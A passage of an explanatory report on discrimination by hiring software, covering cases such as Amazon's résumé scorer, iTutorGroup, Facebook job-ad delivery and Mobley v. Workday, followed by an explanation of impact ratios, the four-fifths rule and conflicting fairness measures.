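Some harms can be measured without averaging across users. If a predator contacts a child through a recommended account, the average wellbeing in a survey of millions of users would barely change, but the company can count the recommendation and the follow request, as Instagram did.

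## Which hiring systems have discriminated, and what has been proved?

Much of the evidence about feeds came from leaks and trials. There have been fewer leaks about hiring tools, and none of the cases below has ended in a trial verdict. The best evidence comes from people who worked on a tool or ran experiments on one, and the weakest from lawsuits that have survived early challenges but in which no one has shown that the software treats one group worse than another.

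### Amazon's résumé scorer

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the software didn't rate men and women alike for technical jobs, as Jeffrey Dastin reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Dastin's sources were five anonymous people familiar with the project.

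Amazon's team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to give little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as writing computer code, and to favour verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

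A shortage of women in the hiring records doesn't always lead a model to mark down the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied to Amazon, and it had hired a tenth of each group, 90 men and 10 women. A model trained to distinguish hired applicants from rejected ones would not learn from this to mark the word down, because it would be about as common in both sets of résumés. A model that scored résumés by their similarity to those of people hired would mark it down, because 90 of those 100 people were men. Rachel Goodman describes Amazon's tool as the second kind in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. If the hiring decisions themselves had been biased, either kind of model would have picked up the bias.

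Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but the models could still have sorted people by sex in other ways, because many of the 50,000 terms available to them could substitute for the ignored ones.

Amazon found the bias through testing about a year into the work, and never let the tool read 100 résumés and pick the five people to hire, which is the role one insider described. Bias wasn't the only reason the company gave up. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, though it might have found the biased tool harder to abandon if the tool had been good at finding engineers.

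Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody outside the company knows whether any woman missed out on a job as a result.

### iTutorGroup's age rule

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued the company. According to the EEOC (2022), iTutorGroup had programmed its application software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants.

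According to HR Dive's account of the EEOC's complaint, the company immediately rejected one applicant, Wendy Pincus, when she gave her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she reapplied about a day later with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information.

A single pair of applications is stronger evidence of bias in a fixed rule than in a human recruiter, because the rule gives the same answer every time. With a recruiter, the pair would prove little, since a different person might have read the second application, or the same person might have been in a better mood. An instant rejection also suggests that nobody had read the application. The company had little else to object to, since the only qualification it required was a bachelor's degree (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, 2023, *EEOC Settles Its First Discrimination Lawsuit Involving Artificial Intelligence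 Hiring Software*). The application form asked for a date of birth, so once the EEOC was involved, the company's own records could show who else the rule had excluded.

iTutorGroup settled in August 2023 for $365,000, which comes to less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant. It denied wrongdoing, Claims Journal (2023) reported, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement bars the company from asking applicants for their birth dates and lets the EEOC monitor it for at least five years. This may have little practical effect, because iTutorGroup had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States.

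A rule that rejects women over 54 takes only one line of ordinary code, though lawyers often call the iTutorGroup case the first AI hiring settlement. Pre-release testing helps companies that don't know what their software does, but if the EEOC's account is right, iTutorGroup would have learned nothing new from it, because somebody there had written the rule on purpose.

### Who sees a job advert on Facebook

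A screening tool can assess only the people who apply, and people apply only for jobs they hear about. An employer that advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's recommendation system selects which members of that audience see the advert, favouring those who seem likely to respond. If men have clicked on adverts for lumber jobs more often than women have, the system will show the next one mostly to men, even if the employer asked to reach everybody.

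For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought adverts for several kinds of job and gave Facebook the same target audience for each. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for jobs with taxi companies reached one that was about 75% Black.

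The researchers tested whether the skew in Facebook's ad delivery came only from the software learning who clicked first. They took pictures likely to appeal to one sex and made them almost transparent, so that software could read them but people saw only a blank. The delivery was still skewed. Viewers can't respond to a picture they can't see, so Facebook's software must have been analyzing the image itself.

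Another possible explanation is that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann controlled for this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by comparing adverts for jobs that need the same qualifications. For example, Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but most of Domino's drivers were men and most of Instacart's were women. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a higher proportion of men than the Instacart advert. The study found no such skew on LinkedIn, so a platform can evidently deliver job adverts without one.

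Facebook settled with US civil rights groups in March 2019 and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. The settlement dealt with employers who wanted to exclude people, but it couldn't fix the problem Ali and colleagues had found, which arose even though they hadn't asked Facebook to exclude anyone.

A second settlement, with the US Justice Department in June 2022, did address delivery. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen an advert with those who were eligible to see it, and corrects differences by sex and estimated race. The case concerned housing, but Meta said it would extend the system to adverts for jobs and credit. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. Because Meta settled, no court decided whether its delivery system had broken the law.

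France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, went further in October 2025, concluding that Facebook's delivery of job adverts indirectly discriminated by sex. The campaign group Global Witness and two French women's organisations had brought the complaint after experiments with job adverts. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion that February. Neither body can force Meta to change anything, and Meta said it disagreed with the French decision. These decisions are the closest that any system in this section has come to an official finding of discrimination. They concern who saw the adverts, and it is not known how many women would have applied or been hired if Facebook had shown them the adverts.

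### Complaints about disabled applicants

HireVue sells software for video interviews in which applicants record answers for employers to assess later. In 2018 the software analysed applicants' speech and facial expressions, according to Dastin. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had dropped the facial analysis, but analysing speech can also cause problems.

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed complaints against HireVue and the software company Intuit with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and sought a promotion. They allege that Intuit required her to take a HireVue interview, refused her request for human captioning, turned her down, and advised her to practise "active listening". They argue that automatic speech recognition makes more mistakes with deaf speakers, and that a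 score based on a faulty transcript would penalise them.

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue says Intuit didn't use its AI assessment in this interview. If that's true, the argument about faulty scores fails, but the argument about captions is unaffected. The applicant couldn't check for herself what the software did with her recording.

In May 2024, the ACLU told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, that the consultancy Aon was misleading employers by marketing its hiring tests as free of bias. The ACLU argues that the questions in one of them, a personality test, track characteristics of autism and of conditions such as depression. Aon replied that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines.

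These complaints are allegations, and they rest more on how the tools work than on counts of who passed. Such counts are hard to get for disability. Employers often record applicants' sex, but many applicants prefer not to disclose a disability, and a deaf person and an autistic person may fail the same interview for unrelated reasons. US disability law partly addresses this by forbidding unjustified tests that screen out even one individual because of a disability. A vendor that compares only large groups could therefore pass its own bias test and still break the law.

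### *Mobley v. Workday*: can a software vendor be liable?

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, and that every employer rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He says another job required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing for that employer.

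Mobley alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and can infer race and age from details such as his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his 1995 graduation. He doesn't claim that the software contains a rule like iTutorGroup's. His surviving claims rest on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

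Workday argued that the discrimination laws didn't apply to it, because they cover employers and employment agencies, and it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in July 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) relies on the laws' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent" of an employer. Rejecting applicants is traditionally an employer's job, so a company that an employer gives this job to becomes the employer's agent. It can be liable for how it does the job, whether a person or a program reads the résumés.

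Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and ignores everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its product plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly participates in that choice by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

She also described a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. In her example, nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

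In the same ruling, Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claim that it discriminated on purpose. She decided that a vendor can be an agent and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was one, but at this stage she had to assume that his factual allegations were true.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: the evidence so far

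Lin thought it telling that so many different employers had rejected Mobley when the common factor was Workday. That was enough to let the case continue, but it is weak statistical evidence. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026), or about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with those odds each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of 100 straight rejections. But if the jobs were competitive enough that the odds were 1 in 50, the chance would be 13%. Finding out whether the software is responsible would require comparing Mobley's record with those of similar applicants who are younger, white or not disabled.

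In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers those who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the two sides to work out which labels count as a recommendation.

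Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination did not justify keeping people uninformed about the case. The plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard of proof, "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and the ruling only allowed them to notify others and invite them to join.

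By then the federal government had changed its position. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. The order is addressed to federal agencies, so private plaintiffs can still sue on this theory, but they have to find the evidence themselves. Mobley's lawyers were slow to do so. In January 2026 Lin wrote that they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), they hadn't demanded records from any of Workday's customers.

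The plaintiffs have done better on points of law. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, not just existing employees, from disparate impact, HR Dive (2026) reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so the age claim could still fail on appeal even if the software is shown to have a disparate impact. In July she refused to let Workday appeal this point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

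Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 let claims under California law go ahead even for people who live and apply for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the tools screen people out for signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin hasn't decided whether a class action will go to trial, though some news reports took the ruling to mean that one would.

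In September, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to approve a class action on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the group of older applicants, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It argues that there is no single system for the court to assess, because customers decide whether to turn the features on and two companies built them using different data. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what had caused the rejections.

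Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If older people do equally badly with the AI switched off, the AI can't be the reason. But most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence, so the two lists would look much alike even if the software made things somewhat worse for older applicants. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews at the same employer before and after it turned the feature on. This might be possible even without applicants' ages, since Lin has pointed out that graduation years could stand in for them.

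No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The company says the claims are false, that its customers control their hiring, and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. The last point may be true, but it wouldn't settle the case, because a tool can have a disparate impact without looking at protected traits. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The test results would be a better answer to Mobley, but the plaintiffs haven't seen them.

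### Eightfold's undisclosed scores

A lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns data collection rather than bias. Eightfold sells software that ranks candidates by their "likelihood of success". According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that the company compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, using personal information from unverified third parties. Eightfold denies this and says it uses data that candidates share or that its customers supply.

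Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, notes that the case raises questions under consumer-reporting law. The main federal law of this kind, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, covers both credit files and the reports that outside companies prepare for employers. An employer must tell the applicant and get permission before obtaining such a report, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can dispute mistakes.

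The case is therefore about disclosure. The plaintiffs have to show that Eightfold's score counts as a report of this kind, and that applicants didn't get the notice and access the law requires. They don't have to show that the score was wrong or that it favoured one group, so they don't need data on millions of other applicants. A victory wouldn't prove that Eightfold's software discriminates, but it would give applicants a copy of what the software had produced about them. Mobley has spent more than three years trying to get this kind of information through the courts.

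### What rejected applicants can't see

Mobley's lawyers asked for Workday's bias-testing data, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. The judge also held that Workday hadn't given up the privilege by telling the public that it tests for bias. A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests and keep the results secret. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) advises companies to have their lawyers direct such tests so that privilege can protect the results. Privilege may encourage testing by some companies that would otherwise fear what they might find, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the tests.

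The plaintiffs also asked Workday for records of people who had applied for jobs with its customers. The judge ruled that these records weren't under Workday's control, although they are stored on its systems. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday.

Most applicants never ask whether a hiring tool discriminated against them. Goodman told Dastin in 2018 that it could be very hard to sue over automated hiring because candidates might never know an employer had used it. Wendy Pincus found out because her rejection was instant and she thought of changing her date of birth. Someone whom a tool ranks 180th out of 244 may hear nothing, or may get the same polite email three weeks later that they would have got if a recruiter had read their whole application. Applying again under a different name wouldn't show whether the tool had discriminated, because the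 ranking also depends on who else has applied. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending a tool thousands of invented résumés, which a job seeker can't do.

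## How are a hiring tool's results compared across groups?

A company with records of everyone its screening tool scored can check whether the tool advances some groups less often than others, which Derek Mobley's lawyers are still trying to find out. The calculation is simple, but the result is harder to interpret because chance, missing records and the choice of cutoff can all change it, and people disagree about what a fair result would be.

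### The basic calculation

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants, where 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

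The four-fifths rule flags any ratio below 0.8. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other US federal bodies adopted in 1978. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

One applicant shouldn't matter that much, and with only 200 applicants a gap of this size could easily be luck. The usual check is a two-proportion test:

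z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same chance of advancing. In the example, it is about 0.07 and the actual gap is 0.10, so z is about 1.4. Statisticians usually call a gap significant when z is above 1.96, because luck alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

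With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, z rises to about 4.5, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The rule and the test can also disagree the other way round, as the last row of this table shows:

| Applicants in each group | Men advancing | Women advancing | Impact ratio | z | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
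| 1,000 | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 4.5 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 48% | 0.96 | 2.8 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

In the last row, the tool comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. The gap is small, but it is statistically significant and so almost certainly real. A tester needs both the ratio, which measures the size of the gap, and z, which measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance. The range in the last column combines the two. In the first row, it runs from a severe disadvantage for women to a slight advantage, so 200 applicants are too few to show whether the tool disadvantages women.

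### When a passing ratio misleads

Many applicants decline to state their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men, 176 of 400 women, and 60 of 200 people who didn't state their sex. Without the last group, the rates are 50% for men and 44% for women, and the ratio is 0.88, which passes. But if all 200 were women, the women's rate would be 236 out of 600, or 39%, and the ratio would be 0.79. If they were all men, the ratio would be 0.98, with men slightly behind. If the 60 the tool advanced from this group were all men and the 140 it rejected were all women, the ratio would be 0.58, the worst case for women.

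A reader of an audit may not even know how many of the missing people advanced. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far a ratio could move in that case by assigning every missing person to one group and supposing that the tool advanced all of them or none. In this example, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.25. The researchers accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group, but a tester who finds that the range includes 0.8 still knows that the missing records could change the audit's conclusion.

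The cutoff can matter even more. The first section's example had a vendor and an employer who used different cutoffs and got different ratios from the same scores. This happens whenever two groups' scores follow bell curves with slightly different averages. If the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small enough to be invisible on a graph of a few dozen applicants, and the groups are the same size, the rates are as follows:

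| Share of all applicants who advance | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 22.8% | 17.2% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.59 |

Every row describes the same tool, but a small difference in averages becomes a large difference at the top of the range, where employers with hundreds of applicants make their choices. New York City's bias-audit law requires auditors of scoring tools to report the share of each group that scores above the median, as in the first row. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore publish a ratio of 0.85 when the ratio for its interview selections is 0.66.

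Pooling is another problem. Gerchick and Akselrod, writing for the ACLU, warn that combining data from several employers may hide stark disparities at one of them. It can even hide a disparity that exists at all of them. Suppose a vendor combines two employers:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
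| Both together | 180 of 500 (36%) | 165 of 500 (33%) | 0.92 |

The tool fails at each employer but passes overall because more of the women applied to the employer that advances a larger share of its applicants. Pooled figures can also show a gap that neither employer caused, if both treat men and women alike but most women apply to the choosier one. A tester should calculate the ratio for each job and employer before combining the results.

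Combining results across groups can hide disparities, just as combining them across employers can. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white men, 60 of 100 white women, 60 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. Men advance at 55% and women at 50%, a ratio of 0.91. The rates for white and Black applicants are also 55% and 50%, so the ratio by race is the same. But Black women advance at 40%, two-thirds of the rate for white women or Black men.

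Combined groups are harder to check because they are smaller, so chance affects their results more. New York's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest groups may have no published ratio. But including small groups can distort the comparison. If everyone has a 50% chance of advancing, a group of ten people has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more through. That group's rate of 80% or higher then becomes the standard, and every other group, advancing at about 50%, appears to fail with a ratio of about 0.63 or less. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, though the definition looks straightforward.

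Small gaps also build up over a hiring process. If a résumé screen, an online test and an automated interview each have a ratio of 0.9 for the same group, all three pass, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

### Three kinds of fairness that conflict

Selection rates take no account of who could do the job. Suppose an employer could somehow learn which applicants were qualified, and found that 60 of the 100 applicants in group A were, but only 30 of the 100 in group B. It might then want any of these from a tool:

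- **Equal selection rates:** the tool advances the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** qualified applicants have the same chance of advancing in both groups, and so do unqualified applicants.
- **Equally reliable scores:** of the people the tool advances, the same share are qualified in both groups.

Each sounds like a minimum requirement, but the employer can't have all of them. Say the tool advances 60 people from group A, 48 of them qualified. The table shows what it could do with group B:

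| | Advanced | Qualified people who advance | Unqualified people who advance | Advanced people who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Group B, equally reliable scores | 30 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 70 (9%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Group B, equal error rates | 45 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| Group B, equal selection rates | 60 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |

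If the scores are equally reliable, an unqualified person in group A is more than three times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified person in group B, and the impact ratio is only 0.5. Equal error rates raise the ratio to 0.75, but nearly half of the people the tool advances from group B are then unqualified, and recruiters may learn to distrust its recommendations for that group. With equal selection rates, an even larger share of the people advanced from group B are unqualified.

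Better engineering won't remove the conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, explained why in 2017 with an identity she applied to scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In hiring terms, let p be the share of a group that is qualified, r the share of its qualified people who advance, f the share of its unqualified people who advance, and v the share of its advanced people who are qualified. The qualified people who advance make up pr of the whole group, and the unqualified people who advance make up (1 − p)f. The second quantity divided by the first must equal (1 − v)/v. Rearranging gives

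f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

For group A, f is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 30%. For group B, with the same v and r, it is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 9%. If p differs between the groups but v and r don't, f must differ too. The only useful exception is a tool that never advances an unqualified person, since v is then 1 and f is zero for everyone.

Even a perfect tool would have unequal selection rates, because it would advance 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. More generally, a group's selection rate is f + p(r − f), where p is the share of the group that is qualified, r is the share of qualified people who advance, and f is the share of unqualified people who advance. If two groups have the same r and f but different p, their selection rates are equal only when r equals f, which means that qualified people are no more likely to advance than unqualified ones.

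These comparisons depend on how the employer measured who was qualified. If managers rate group B's work unfairly, the true number of qualified people in group B might be 60, the same as in group A. The version with "equally reliable" scores would then pass over at least half of them while appearing accurate.

For most applicants, the worst mistake a hiring tool can make is to reject someone who could have done the work, which is an argument for giving qualified people in every group the same chance. Employers can rarely check whether a tool does this because they don't see how the people they rejected would have performed. Selection rates are popular partly because employers can calculate them just by counting who applied and who advanced in each group.

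### What the law asks about a gap

A low impact ratio doesn't by itself make a tool unlawful in the United States. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. It lost because both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well, even though the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate.

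Congress later wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out how a case now proceeds. The applicant has to show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the gap.

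If a tool for scoring payroll clerks included a bookkeeping exercise that produced a gap between groups, the employer could explain why the exercise matters to the job. A penalty for career breaks would be harder to defend. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose test had an adverse impact was expected to validate it by producing evidence that the scores were related to the work.

The Justice Department now wants a much weaker requirement. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also concluded that aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. Few screening tools would fail under that reading. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and it can't protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's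 *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

The office mainly objects that the older approach pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven held a promotion exam for its firefighters, found that white firefighters had outperformed others, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact claim. The Court ruled that discarding the results was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

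The case supports testing early. New Haven discovered the gap after people had studied for the exam and passed it, so any remedy would take something away from them. A developer who compares two versions of a tool before anyone has applied avoids this problem. The Court also said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

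The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who chose the version with the smaller racial gap might then be breaking the law. This view is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate impact case, which the office accepts and which makes an employer liable for refusing that kind of alternative.

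### Searching for a less discriminatory version

An applicant who sues has to propose a better version of a model they have probably never seen, but the developer can train dozens of versions and compare them. Often several will predict job performance about equally well while advancing different applicants, so one of these may have a smaller gap between groups than another.

To do this before release, the developer first decides how to measure good performance and how much of it the employer could reasonably give up. It then trains versions that use different features, different training records or a different definition of success, and runs each one on applicants whose records it kept out of the training. For a payroll job, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

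| Version | Advanced applicants who do the job well | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 70% | 0.74 |
| Ignoring career breaks | 70% | 0.84 |
| Ignoring career breaks and years of experience | 63% | 0.90 |
| Ignoring career breaks, adding a bookkeeping exercise | 73% | 0.86 |

Releasing the first version would be hard to justify once the second exists. The third has a higher ratio, but the employer could fairly argue that it isn't equally effective. The last is better than the first on both measures, but it takes more of applicants' time, and people with caring responsibilities might drop out before finishing the exercise. The developer should count those who drop out as applicants, or the ratio will look better than it is.

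National Law Review's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Bias in Employment Decision-Making* (2025) adds fixes that don't change the model, such as moving the cutoff or changing when and how recruiters use the tool. In the earlier table of cutoffs, advancing the top 20% instead of the top 5% raised the ratio from 0.66 to 0.76, but it would also give recruiters four times as many applications to read.

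Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so developers can't close a gap in results by giving each group its own cutoff. A developer can use applicants' sex to measure the gap between men and women, but the finished tool can't add points to an applicant's score because of their sex.

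Searching through many versions can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose 50 versions all have a true ratio of 0.80, and the developer tests each on a different 500 men and 500 women. The version with the best result would probably show a ratio above 0.9 by chance. Developers usually test every version on the same applicants, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. They can correct for it by testing the chosen version again on applicants whose data wasn't used to choose it. A company that skips this test may fool itself, and one that wants to mislead others can select whichever data or model gives the best numbers. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier researchers who call this "discrimination-hacking".

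The search can also go wrong if the employer measures performance poorly. If the employer measures only how long people stay in the job, two versions of the tool may look equally good even though one would find much better clerks. Employers also have performance data only for the people they hired, so predictions are often least reliable for the kinds of people they used to reject.

### Is the four-fifths rule worth keeping?

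In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding its guidelines on employee selection, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The 2–1 vote covered the four-fifths rule but left disparate impact liability under Title VII in place, because Congress created it, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The plan would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to an EEOC summary quoted by National Law Review. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's guide to the agency's agenda, lists the removal of related record-keeping requirements as a separate proposal.

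The four-fifths rule ignores sample size, so it raises false alarms when there are few applicants. If 20 men and 20 women apply and each applicant has a 50% chance of advancing, one sex's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. With 1,000 of each, this will almost never happen.

The rule's result also depends on whether you count the people who advance or the people who don't. If a tool advances 95% of men and 76% of women, the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the tool passes. But it rejects 24% of women and only 5% of men, so a woman is nearly five times as likely to be turned away. This matters for basic screening questions, which most applicants get through.

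The EEOC itself has called the 0.8 rule "merely a rule of thumb", but a vendor can easily present a ratio of 0.81 as proof that its product is fair. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the guidelines as a whole, saying they work as "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate". An employer worried about lawsuits may find it easier to make the numbers match than to prove that its test is valid.

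That risk is real, but the rule allows fairly large differences between groups. If half of the men advance, the employer can advance between 40% and 62.5% of the women without being flagged. Even outside that range, it can defend the tool by showing that it is job-related. A significance test allows a large employer much smaller differences. With 10,000 applicants in each group, it would flag rates of 50% and 48%.

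The rule is also simple enough for a small firm to apply without hiring a statistician. It doesn't require agreement about who was qualified, which is usually the hardest thing to establish. Because the threshold is the same for every tool, companies can't set it after seeing the results, and vendors can't choose whichever test their product passes.

Employers still have reason to compare results across groups, whatever the EEOC does. Dubravka Tosic, who analyses data for discrimination cases, told Bloomberg Government that a company facing a lawsuit will need documentation and data to defend itself. Some employers may stop making these comparisons anyway. Labour economists told the same outlet that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years, and ending them saves money.

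The four-fifths rule can flag possible bias, but passing it doesn't by itself show that a tool is fair. A ratio below 0.8 is worth investigating if there are enough applicants to rule out chance. A ratio above 0.8 is weak evidence of fairness unless the tester has used the employer's real cutoff, separated the jobs and accounted for missing people. Publishing the number of applicants and the number advanced for each group, job and cutoff would let anyone calculate the ratio, the value of z and the range, but it wouldn't explain the gap. The same 50 and 40 could result if the tool marks down women's names, if it penalises career breaks, or if the men who applied that month had more experience.

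## What do matched résumés reveal about screening tools and the people who use them?

Matched résumés can help explain a gap between groups. The tester submits pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail, usually the name, and counts how often the results differ. Experience can't explain a gap between the applicants in a pair, because it is the same for both.

### The original experiments on employers

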